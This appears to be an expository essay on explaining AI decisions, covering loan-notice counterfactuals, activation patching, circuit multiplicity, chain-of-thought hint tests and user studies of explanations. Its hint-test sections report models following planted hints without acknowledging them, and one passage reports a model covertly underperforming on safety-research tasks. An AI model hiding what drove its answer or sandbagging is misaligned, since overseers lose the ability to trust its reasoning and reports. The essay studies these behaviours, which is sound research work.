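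Letting outsiders test a system can expose the lender's formula. Ana could work out the entire formula from her own score and three trial scores, each with one input changed. Trials that return only "approve" or "refuse" reveal less about the formula, so the lender could allow more of them. The trials must also go through the whole procedure, or Ana could run hundreds without finding the filter that refused her.

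The lender can name what its own logs might show, Ana what her own papers might show, and a regulator at least one thing that the lender did not choose. The record should also state what the lender will do if any of it turns up:

> We will approve this application if you show that your savings were at least 10,000 when you applied. We will withdraw this explanation if our log shows that anything other than your score decided the case. The regulator may submit 50 altered applications of its choosing, and we will publish any result that our stated rule does not predict.

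## Asking these questions of language models

The regulator can learn something from 50 altered applications because the lender's program takes three facts and returns one score. Suppose the lender replaces it with a language model, which reads a letter from Ana and writes back, "We cannot offer you a loan because your income is too low." All six questions still make sense, but the lender must decide more things before it can answer any of them.

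A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score (a *logit*), converts the logits into probabilities, and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next step.

The output to explain may be a single word, the whole answer or, if the model searched a credit register before replying, a course of action. Even questions about the same word can differ, since asking why the model wrote "cannot" rather than "can" is about the loan, while asking why it wrote "cannot" rather than "are unable to" is only about wording. The output can also vary by chance. If the model refuses Ana in 18 out of 20 runs on the same letter and approves her in the other two, the lender has to explain a rate.

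The words in a letter depend on one another far more than savings and income do. In "I do not have a landline", deleting "not" reverses the meaning, and deleting "landline" leaves a broken sentence unlike most of the text the model learned from. An influence score for a single word is therefore hard to interpret. It is usually clearer to change a fact, such as every mention of Ana's income from 40 to 52, and run the model again.

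The model also gave its own explanation, that her income is too low. Her income may have decided the case, or the model may have written this only because refusal letters often contain the phrase. The rewritten letter tests whether her income mattered. If the model still refuses her in 17 out of 20 runs with an income of 52, her income had little effect on the decision.

### Copying values from one run into another

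Rewriting letters shows which facts change the answer but not which steps inside the model produce it. *Mechanistic interpretability* studies those steps to work out what computation a neural network carries out. A language model has many layers, each containing *attention heads*, which carry information from one word's position to another's, and blocks of *neurons*, which transform the information at each position. The numbers these components produce during a run are the model's *activations*.

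Activation patching is an intervention on those numbers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
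4. Repeat for the other components.

The second prompt works as a foil. If it asks about the Louvre, the question is why the model answers Rome rather than Paris. If it is "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching finds where the model represents the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds what determines which fact about the building the model retrieves. An older technique, *ablation*, sets a component to zero, which disturbs the answer if the component matters for identifying the building, the language or the fact to retrieve.

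Comparing two prompts, like comparing Ana with Ben, leaves out whatever the two share. If an analyst swaps Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of", patching won't find a component that represents that the answer must be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

### Two components that do the same job

Patching can run in either direction. To test whether a component suffices for a behaviour, an analyst *restores* it by copying its value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, then checks whether the behaviour returns. Copying a value the other way *disrupts* the component, and if the behaviour stops, the model needs that component to produce it.

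Suppose components A and B in the lender's model each detect a mention of bankruptcy, and a third component, C, makes the model refuse if either is active. The model refuses a letter that mentions a bankruptcy and approves an otherwise identical letter that doesn't.

| Patch | Decision | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the letter without a bankruptcy | Refuse | A suffices |
| Disrupt A in the letter with a bankruptcy | Refuse | The model doesn't need A |
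| Disrupt B in the letter with a bankruptcy | Refuse | The model doesn't need B |
| Disrupt A and B together | Approve | The model needs one of them |

An analyst who only disrupted components one at a time would find C and miss both detectors. If C instead required both A and B, the results would reverse. Restoring either detector alone would do nothing, and disrupting either would stop the refusal.

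Real models contain similar pairs. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, researchers found attention heads that copy the right name into the answer, and backup heads that do little until someone disables the first ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this effect in which the backups restored about 70% of what was lost. At that rate, disabling a head that added 10 points to a logit would lower the logit by only 3, so the head would appear to add only 3.

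Restoring can mislead as well. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". In a run on two random words, restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because the neuron's restored value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring the answer back, since "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is therefore sufficient in this test, even though the neuron depended on the head in the original run.

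### What a group of neurons explains

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that carries out a task. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a circuit requires all of four results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

An explanation can pass some of these tests and still leave the foil unexplained. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions hardly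 changed the preference, and the values were nearly the same whichever country the question was about. The strength of the model's preference depended partly on these neurons, but they don't explain why it chose Paris rather than Stockholm.

Yavuz also used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step, here Simba. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate step to the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect.

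Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference, though Yavuz measured this only in the logits and didn't check what the models then wrote. So it is true that these 12 neurons changed the answer, but wrong to infer that changing it required all 12, or those 12 in particular.

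### Several circuits for one behaviour

The same problem arises with whole circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "one or the other but not both" from two inputs. It was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and 85 of these reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 different ways. Networks trained on several tasks at once allowed fewer readings, which gives some hope for larger models.

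Researchers can't count every circuit in a large model, but they can look for a second after finding the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 by penalising the search for reusing connections. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that each chose the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off. The two circuits shared 96 connections, 4.1% of all those in either. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and could find other good circuits after forbidding any one of the three.

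They argue that the alternatives coexist in normal operation and are not backups that start working only after damage. Their own figures leave some doubt about that. With the first circuit removed and everything else left on, GPT-2 chose the right name only 46% of the time, although the second circuit had lost just 96 of its connections. Either the shared connections matter a great deal or the rest of the model interferes, so a circuit that can do the task alone may not be what does it in the intact model.

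Circuits that look different may also compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, in which the model is given A B C D and must later continue A B C with D. They varied how common the words were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search for a circuit finds one of many interchangeable ones.

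In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit behind GPT-2's behaviour on the John-and-Mary task, using 15,840 combinations of published settings. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each resulting circuit into a statement for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers, and the second most common attributed it mainly to the late layers. The circuits were not interchangeable, because whether one got a sentence right barely predicted whether another would.

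Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept one search method, while Mahale changed the method, the way of disabling components and the measure of success. A different measure of success is arguably a different question, and fixing the measure reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single setting. But the rate of disagreement only fell to 59.4%, so most of it remained. Search methods also disagreed in other models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits two search methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

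A provider that files such evidence should therefore call it "a circuit" rather than "the circuit", name the search settings, and report what other reasonable settings would have found. Mahale's circuits agreed more often than random circuits of the same size, but not often enough for an auditor to rely on a single one.

### Whether the model mentions a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It reads like an explanation, and people can follow it without access to the model's internals. To test it, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

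Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used six types of hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given the same answer before, and an answer key obtained without permission.

| Study | Model | Hint acknowledged, when it changed the answer |
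|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (the lowest of the 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (the highest) | 89.9% |

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 don't show that it became more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge counted more things as an acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it. A second way of judging Young's transcripts raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rate also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

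Another of Young's comparisons matters more for someone like Ana, because a lender might check a model's reasoning but send her only the final answer. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could usually answer. They measured the share of all questions on which a model took a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer without a hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. These numbers aren't comparable with those in the table, which exclude questions on which the model didn't take the hint.

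They also disguised the hint as arithmetic. With A as 0, B as 1 and so on, "(X + D) mod 4" is the remainder when 23 + 3 is divided by 4, which is 2, or C. For most models, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it was then barely above chance, probably because they had to write out the working to use the hint. But a model may also be less likely to follow a hint once it has to reason about it openly, and the results fit both explanations.

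### What silence about a hint proves

The hint test shows whether adding a hint changes the model's answer and whether the model acknowledges the hint. The first is a question about what change would have altered the result, and the researcher knows the answer before reading the model's reasoning. The test does not show whether the written reasoning produced the answer, or what influences the model when nobody has planted a hint.

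Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed in more than a fifth of cases in many of their settings, so the reasoning had affected the answer in those cases. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which then leads it to the professor's answer. The argument is a cause of the answer, but a reader won't learn from it why it was one-sided.

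Their other evidence is weaker. When they let a small model, Gemma, try again and again, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90%. If the attempts are independent and each mentions the professor with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

which is already 89% when p is 13%. Ana receives one letter, and a model that acknowledges the hint one time in eight will usually leave it out. With two less conspicuous hints, more attempts hardly helped.

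Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They would still use it for communication and monitoring, if whoever relies on it also reports a test of its faithfulness. They disagree with Zaman and Srivastava less than the two papers' titles suggest, because Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful and also want other tests used alongside it. On either view, a lender can treat the model's stated reason as a claim to test by changing the fact it cites, and shouldn't count the statement as evidence of its own accuracy.

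### Explaining a course of action

Models that act as agents read emails, files and search results as they work, so what influenced them may not be in the user's request. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models signs of a person's preferences, such as political views. The signs were either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. Some were plain summaries and others were raw emails or browsing records. Gema and colleagues then took the answers that followed the preference and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

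Every model recorded that decision less often when the information came through a tool, and also when it had to infer the preference. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between tool and user message for seven of the 15 and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because they became less open about the user's message. Like the hint test, this test measures what models report in their reasoning, and Gema and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the reasoning caused the answer.

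One can also explain an agent's conduct by changing one thing about its task and comparing the results, without reading its reasoning. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* contains such a comparison. By OpenAI's figures, its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on matched coding tasks when the work was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. Because the tasks were matched, the difference can be attributed to the framing, but OpenAI reported that it had not found the exact cause.

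The comparison also doesn't show that the framing caused any particular failure, although the framing is a good explanation of why the two rates differ. The model left 90 items in 100 unfinished under the safety framing and 84 under the capabilities framing. If the safety framing never helped, 84 of those 90 would have gone unfinished under the capabilities framing too.

### What interpretability should aim for

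Researchers disagree about what a mechanistic explanation has to achieve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that the structure a trained network has learned contains explanations of its behaviour, and that interpretability should extract them. They call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer. The two banks that checked gender and credit in opposite orders made identical decisions, so an account of one bank's procedure would be behaviourally faithful to the other's but would give the steps in the wrong order.

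On this view, finding several circuits with the same output does not show that there are several right explanations, because most of them may fail the stricter standard. Méloux and colleagues' tiny network is a harder case. They wrote down two procedures for the task and looked for places in the network whose values behaved like each procedure's intermediate steps, even when those values were changed from outside. Both procedures passed perfectly. Requiring an explanation to account for every internal value might separate them, but nobody knows whether this still stricter test would leave exactly one explanation in a large model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit that their programme rests on the conjecture that people can understand the procedures networks learn.

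The opposing view is that an explanation's value lies in how much it improves performance on a stated task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* applies this to mechanistic interpretability as well as to advice for doctors, and Bordt and colleagues likewise think their demand for a specific question extends to research on a network's internals. Having several correct explanations is then not a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make identical predictions, and they use whichever suits the problem.

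Judging an explanation by a task can still involve examining the model's internals. Suppose the lender wants its model to stop counting bankruptcies against applicants. An analyst restores component A, sees the refusal return and reports that A is the bankruptcy detector. That explanation is good enough to predict what the model does when A is active. But if the lender then disables A, the model will still refuse people for bankruptcies because of component B. The lender would then learn that the explanation was incomplete, which it would not have learned if it had only wanted to predict refusals.

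The task standard is limited because someone has to think of each task first. An explanation that matched the model's actual steps should also work on tasks nobody had planned for, which is the strongest reason to want one. Until researchers can show that they have found such an explanation, a lender can claim only that its own explanation passed the tests the lender names.

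## Testing whether the audience can use the answer

An explanation can pass every test that compares it with the model and still be useless to the person who receives it. Three separate tests are needed to show that the explanation is faithful to the model, that the person understands it, and that the person makes better decisions with it.

Suppose the lender sends Ana her influence scores, measured against all applicants: −6 for income, −4 for the landline and −2 for savings. The scores are faithful, but she may take the −2 to mean that saving more could gain her only 2 points. Now suppose the lender tells her that approval requires 60 points and she has 48. She understands this well enough to predict that a friend with 59 points will be refused, but she still doesn't know how much to save.

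People can also make better decisions without a faithful explanation. A lender that printed "save as much as you can" on every refusal would reveal nothing about its formula. Ana would still do better with that advice than with a correct notice about her income and landline, because following it would eventually bring her savings to 10.

Researchers mostly test faithfulness. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 56% claimed to evaluate it, but only 11% included a user study.

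### Predicting what the system will do

One way to test understanding is to ask people to predict the system's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

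A forward test might use an applicant with an income of 45, savings of 5 and no landline, who scores 55 points and is refused by the lender. If the lender refuses half of all applicants, people will often guess correctly by luck, so the test needs a comparison group that gets no explanation. An explanation written for that applicant may also reveal the decision, since anyone who reads "insufficient income" can tell that the lender refused.

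Asking people to predict the result of a change is a stronger test. People who know only that the lender refused Ana for insufficient income and no landline will probably expect, wrongly, that savings of 10 would make no difference.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. For instance, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the explanations came second.

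The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the altered question. Other explanations distracted people with plausible details. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

Studies with people are slow, so researchers often have language models make the predictions instead. In Hong and Roth's tests, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, far more than they helped the volunteers. A model's predictions matched the volunteers' on the same questions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations that were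 confident and specific but often wrong helped weak models predict but misled strong ones. A lender that tested its notices on a language model would therefore learn little about whether Ana could use them.

### Doing the real task

A prediction test makes people study the explanation, which they may not do when making their own decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked about their fat content. A simulated AI, right three times in four, explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

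In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers and were right 64% of the time, whether the explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 63% of the time with similar meals but only 48% with ingredient lists, a difference that the prediction test had not shown.

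Explanations did help overall in that second experiment. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with the AI's advice alone and 46% with no AI. But they would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy over 20 decisions per person, but they made people follow GPT-4o more often, whether it was right or wrong.

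*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's accuracy on reasoning puzzles after they saw an AI's answer and again after they saw its explanation. When the AI was wrong, accuracy stayed at 33.67%, so the explanations did not appear to help people catch its mistakes. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%.

Explanations can improve decisions when designed to do so. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 2,452 volunteers whether short texts came from a person or an AI, and gave them hints from leading language models about what to look for. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time. The researchers trained a simulator on these decisions, then trained a language model to write hints that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer.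 In a new randomised experiment, people given those hints were right about 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more than with the alternatives.

That is a real gain, but it doesn't show that the hints explained anything. A model that is good at detecting AI text may have learned to steer readers towards its verdict. This hardly matters to anyone who only wants correct decisions, but an auditor who wants to know how the model reached its verdict would also need a test of faithfulness.

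### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

Asking people whether they trust an explanation or find it helpful is much easier than testing whether they can use it, but their ratings can favor the less useful explanation. In the real task that Buçinca and colleagues set, people rated their trust in the AI higher with ingredient lists than with similar meals (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), although they were worse at noticing its errors with the lists. In the prediction task, they trusted it more with similar meals.

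Shu and colleagues also tested hints from a model trained on what people prefer, and these too led to worse decisions than hints from a model trained on what people decide.

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, point out that people may also trust a model because of its past performance or the reputation of whoever promotes it. Ana might rate a notice highly because she has banked with the lender for years. Even so, 58.8% of the practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey wanted their explanations to enhance trust, and only 11.8% had run a user study. Ratings are still useful, because applicants who find a notice insulting or unreadable may not act on it. But a lender that kept rewriting its notice until applicants were satisfied could still end up answering the wrong question.

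### The best an explanation could do

If an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, the explanation may be bad, or the decisions may have had no room to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman, shows how to tell these cases apart. The evaluator first specifies the *actions* a person can take, the *states* of the world the person is unsure about, and the *payoff* for each action in each state. The evaluator then uses data to estimate the probability of each state given what the person can see.

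Suppose a loan officer approves or refuses borrowers without knowing who will repay. As in the earlier example with a government guarantee, a repaid loan earns 100, an unpaid one loses 400, and a refusal earns nothing. The probabilities come from the 200 past borrowers whose addresses and landlines the lender recorded.

Without looking at any file, the officer can do no better than approve everyone. Since 85% repay, this earns 100 × 0.85 − 400 × 0.15 = 25 per applicant. With the files, the best policy is to approve only people with a settled address, 95% of whom repay. That earns 75 on each of them, and they make up six in ten applicants, so the average is 45. In general,

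best attainable score = average over all files of the highest expected payoff, given the file

and nobody working from the same information can expect to beat it.

Suppose the officer actually approves anyone who has a settled address or a landline, which earns 40 on average, and that an explanation raises this to 42. The paper's three measures are then:

| Value of the explanation | What it compares | For this officer |
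|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Best score with the file and best score without it | 45 − 25 = 20 |
| Human-complementary | Best score with the file and best score from knowing only the officer's unaided decisions | 45 − 40 = 5 |
| Behavioural | The officer's average score with the explanation and without it | 42 − 40 = 2 |

The gain of 2 should be judged against the 5 that was available rather than against 20, because the officer was already using most of what the file contains. The theoretical value depends only on the decision, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is close to zero, there is little point in testing any explanation for that decision. Measuring the human-complementary value requires a pilot in which people decide without explanations, and measuring the behavioural value requires an experiment that assigns explanations at random.

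### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

A hypothetical reasoner knows how likely every kind of borrower is to repay and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The reasoner already has the borrower's file and the model's prediction, and then receives an explanation.

The software used a fixed rule to compute that explanation from the file and the prediction, so no other explanation was possible. Seeing it rules out nothing that the reasoner still thought possible, so the chance of repayment, the best action and its expected payoff all stay the same. The explanation can't lower the score either, because the reasoner is free to ignore it. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing if the file contains everything the model reads.

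Anyone who expects such an explanation to help is therefore assuming that people fall short of this ideal, and they do. The paper describes two ways an explanation can compensate. Someone who can't take in the whole file may find it easier to work from a few highlighted facts. Someone who knows the odds but chooses carelessly may use the explanation to judge whether the prediction is right. But a person who doesn't know how the file, the prediction and the outcome are related has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation, and benefits only if the explanation includes the odds.

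The proof applies to the officer, whose decision is about borrowers. It doesn't apply to Ana, because her decision is about the lender's formula, which she doesn't know. "Savings of 10 would have been enough" would be new information even to a perfect reasoner in her place, because nobody could work it out from her application and the refusal alone.

### X-rays, hotel reviews and a toxic model

The paper's medical example is deciding whether to order an invasive biopsy after seeing a patient's chest X-ray. Ordering the biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and not ordering it scores 0.5. The best attainable score with the X-rays was about 0.12 higher than the best score without them, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so explanations had room to help. On their own, all four kinds of explanation tested carried much less information than the X-rays did, though showing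 a similar patient did better than LIME or SHAP.

The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. A rule-based program produced these decisions from radiologists' written reports, so the figure is weak evidence of what doctors miss, though it would suggest they used almost none of the available information if the decisions had been theirs. The 0.12 is also an estimate that depends on how the researchers grouped similar X-rays, because no two are identical.

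The paper also reanalysed two experiments with real people. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive.

| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, important words highlighted | +10 |
| Hotel reviews, similar reviews shown | +8 |
| Hotel reviews, random words highlighted | +7 |
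| Books and beers, four kinds of explanation | −2 to +1 |

Random highlighting carries no information about the model, yet it helped nearly as much as real highlighting, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely. Without the random highlighting as a control, the researchers could easily have credited all 10 points to the explanation's content.

For the books and beers, the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgments didn't already reflect. The paper argues that its method would have predicted the disappointing result. That is plausible, but the paper made the calculation after the result was known.

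In the interpretability example, one small language model was trained on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. A third language model, Qwen3-14B, had to tell which of the two had produced a text, given one to five features from a sparse autoencoder. The information available stopped growing after three features. Accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, then rose by 2 percentage points with three and by 4 with five. Because the decision-maker was a language model, the example shows how the measures work, but not whether such features help human auditors.

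### What 370 effect sizes can show

*Explanations are a Means to an End* supports its case with a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It correctly reports that the meta-analysis found no significant improvement from explanations in AI-assisted decisions, but wrongly says that it covered 370 studies. The meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size here is the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual results, and one experiment can supply several.

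| People working with AI, compared with | With an explanation (142 effect sizes) | Without one (228) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.25 | −0.21 |

People did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to either result. The margin of error on every figure is at least 0.1, so explanations could still have a modest benefit or harm.

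In the meta-analysis, experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that included an explanation did not, on average, get better results than those that didn't. This can't show that explanations don't work, because the meta-analysis recorded only whether one was given. A list of influence scores and a counterfactual both counted as "yes", even if only one of them answered the participants' question. If good answers helped and mismatched ones did harm, the average effect could be near zero. The experiments with and without explanations also differed in other ways, such as in their tasks and participants. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the loan officer's position, not Ana's.

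Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since done the same for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. This time, experiments that included explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call the analysis exploratory and warn that it doesn't establish causes, since those experiments may have other helpful features. They also made many comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. The result is a reason to doubt that explanations never help, but it doesn't show which explanations help.

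### A test of Ana's notice

Ana's lender currently gives insufficient income and the missing landline as its reasons. In a draft of a new notice, the lender promises approval with savings of at least 11,000 and an income of at least 38,000. It has already checked this promise against its program. It now has to find out whether people in Ana's position plan better with the new notice than with the old one.

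The test includes 200 recently refused applicants. Each receives Ana's application with one of the two notices, assigned at random so that 100 people get each. The test excludes online crowdworkers, although they would be easier to find, because they tended to benefit less from AI than other participants in the 2026 meta-analysis. The comparison group gets the current notice because the new one would replace it.

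Each participant then chooses one of five plans for Ana's next year and earns a bonus if the lender's program would approve her at the end of that year.

| Plan | Income | Savings | Landline | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a pay rise | 46 | 4 | no | 54 | Refuse |
| Pay 500 for a landline | 40 | 3.5 | yes | 57 | Refuse |
| Save one thousand, to match Ben | 40 | 5 | no | 50 | Refuse |
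| Save seven thousand | 40 | 11 | no | 62 | Approve |
| Save seven thousand but work fewer hours | 36 | 11 | no | 58 | Refuse |

Participants don't see the last two columns. Those who guessed would be right 20% of the time. Readers of the current notice will probably favour the first two plans. Readers of the new notice who remember the savings figure but overlook the income condition will be drawn to the last plan.

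The participants choose a plan before they answer any other questions. If the lender quizzed them first or had them think aloud, they would read the notice more carefully than they would at home. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, most preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. People had also preferred those explanations in the prediction task, but not in the real one. After choosing, the participants predict the lender's decision on a few altered applications, which helps locate any misunderstanding. They rate the notice last, and the ratings don't affect whether it passes.

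The lender wants at least 80% of readers to choose the plan that works. If exactly 80 of the 100 did so, the true rate could still be little more than 70%. With 88, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 80%, so the lender must rewrite the notice if fewer than 88 people choose correctly. It can use the wrong choices to decide what to change. If most of the people who chose wrongly picked shorter hours, the income condition needs to be more prominent.

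The new notice must also beat the current one by more than chance would explain. If 88 people succeed with the new notice, it passes only if at most 77 succeed with the current one. If more do, the plans may have been too easy to tell apart, and the lender should repeat the test with harder ones before drawing a conclusion. The lender should test any rewritten notice on new participants, since the first group has already seen the plans.

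Choosing a plan on a screen is much easier than saving seven thousand. Once the new notice has passed the on-screen test, the lender could randomly send each real applicant one of the two versions for a few months, then compare how many in each group reapply and get the loan.
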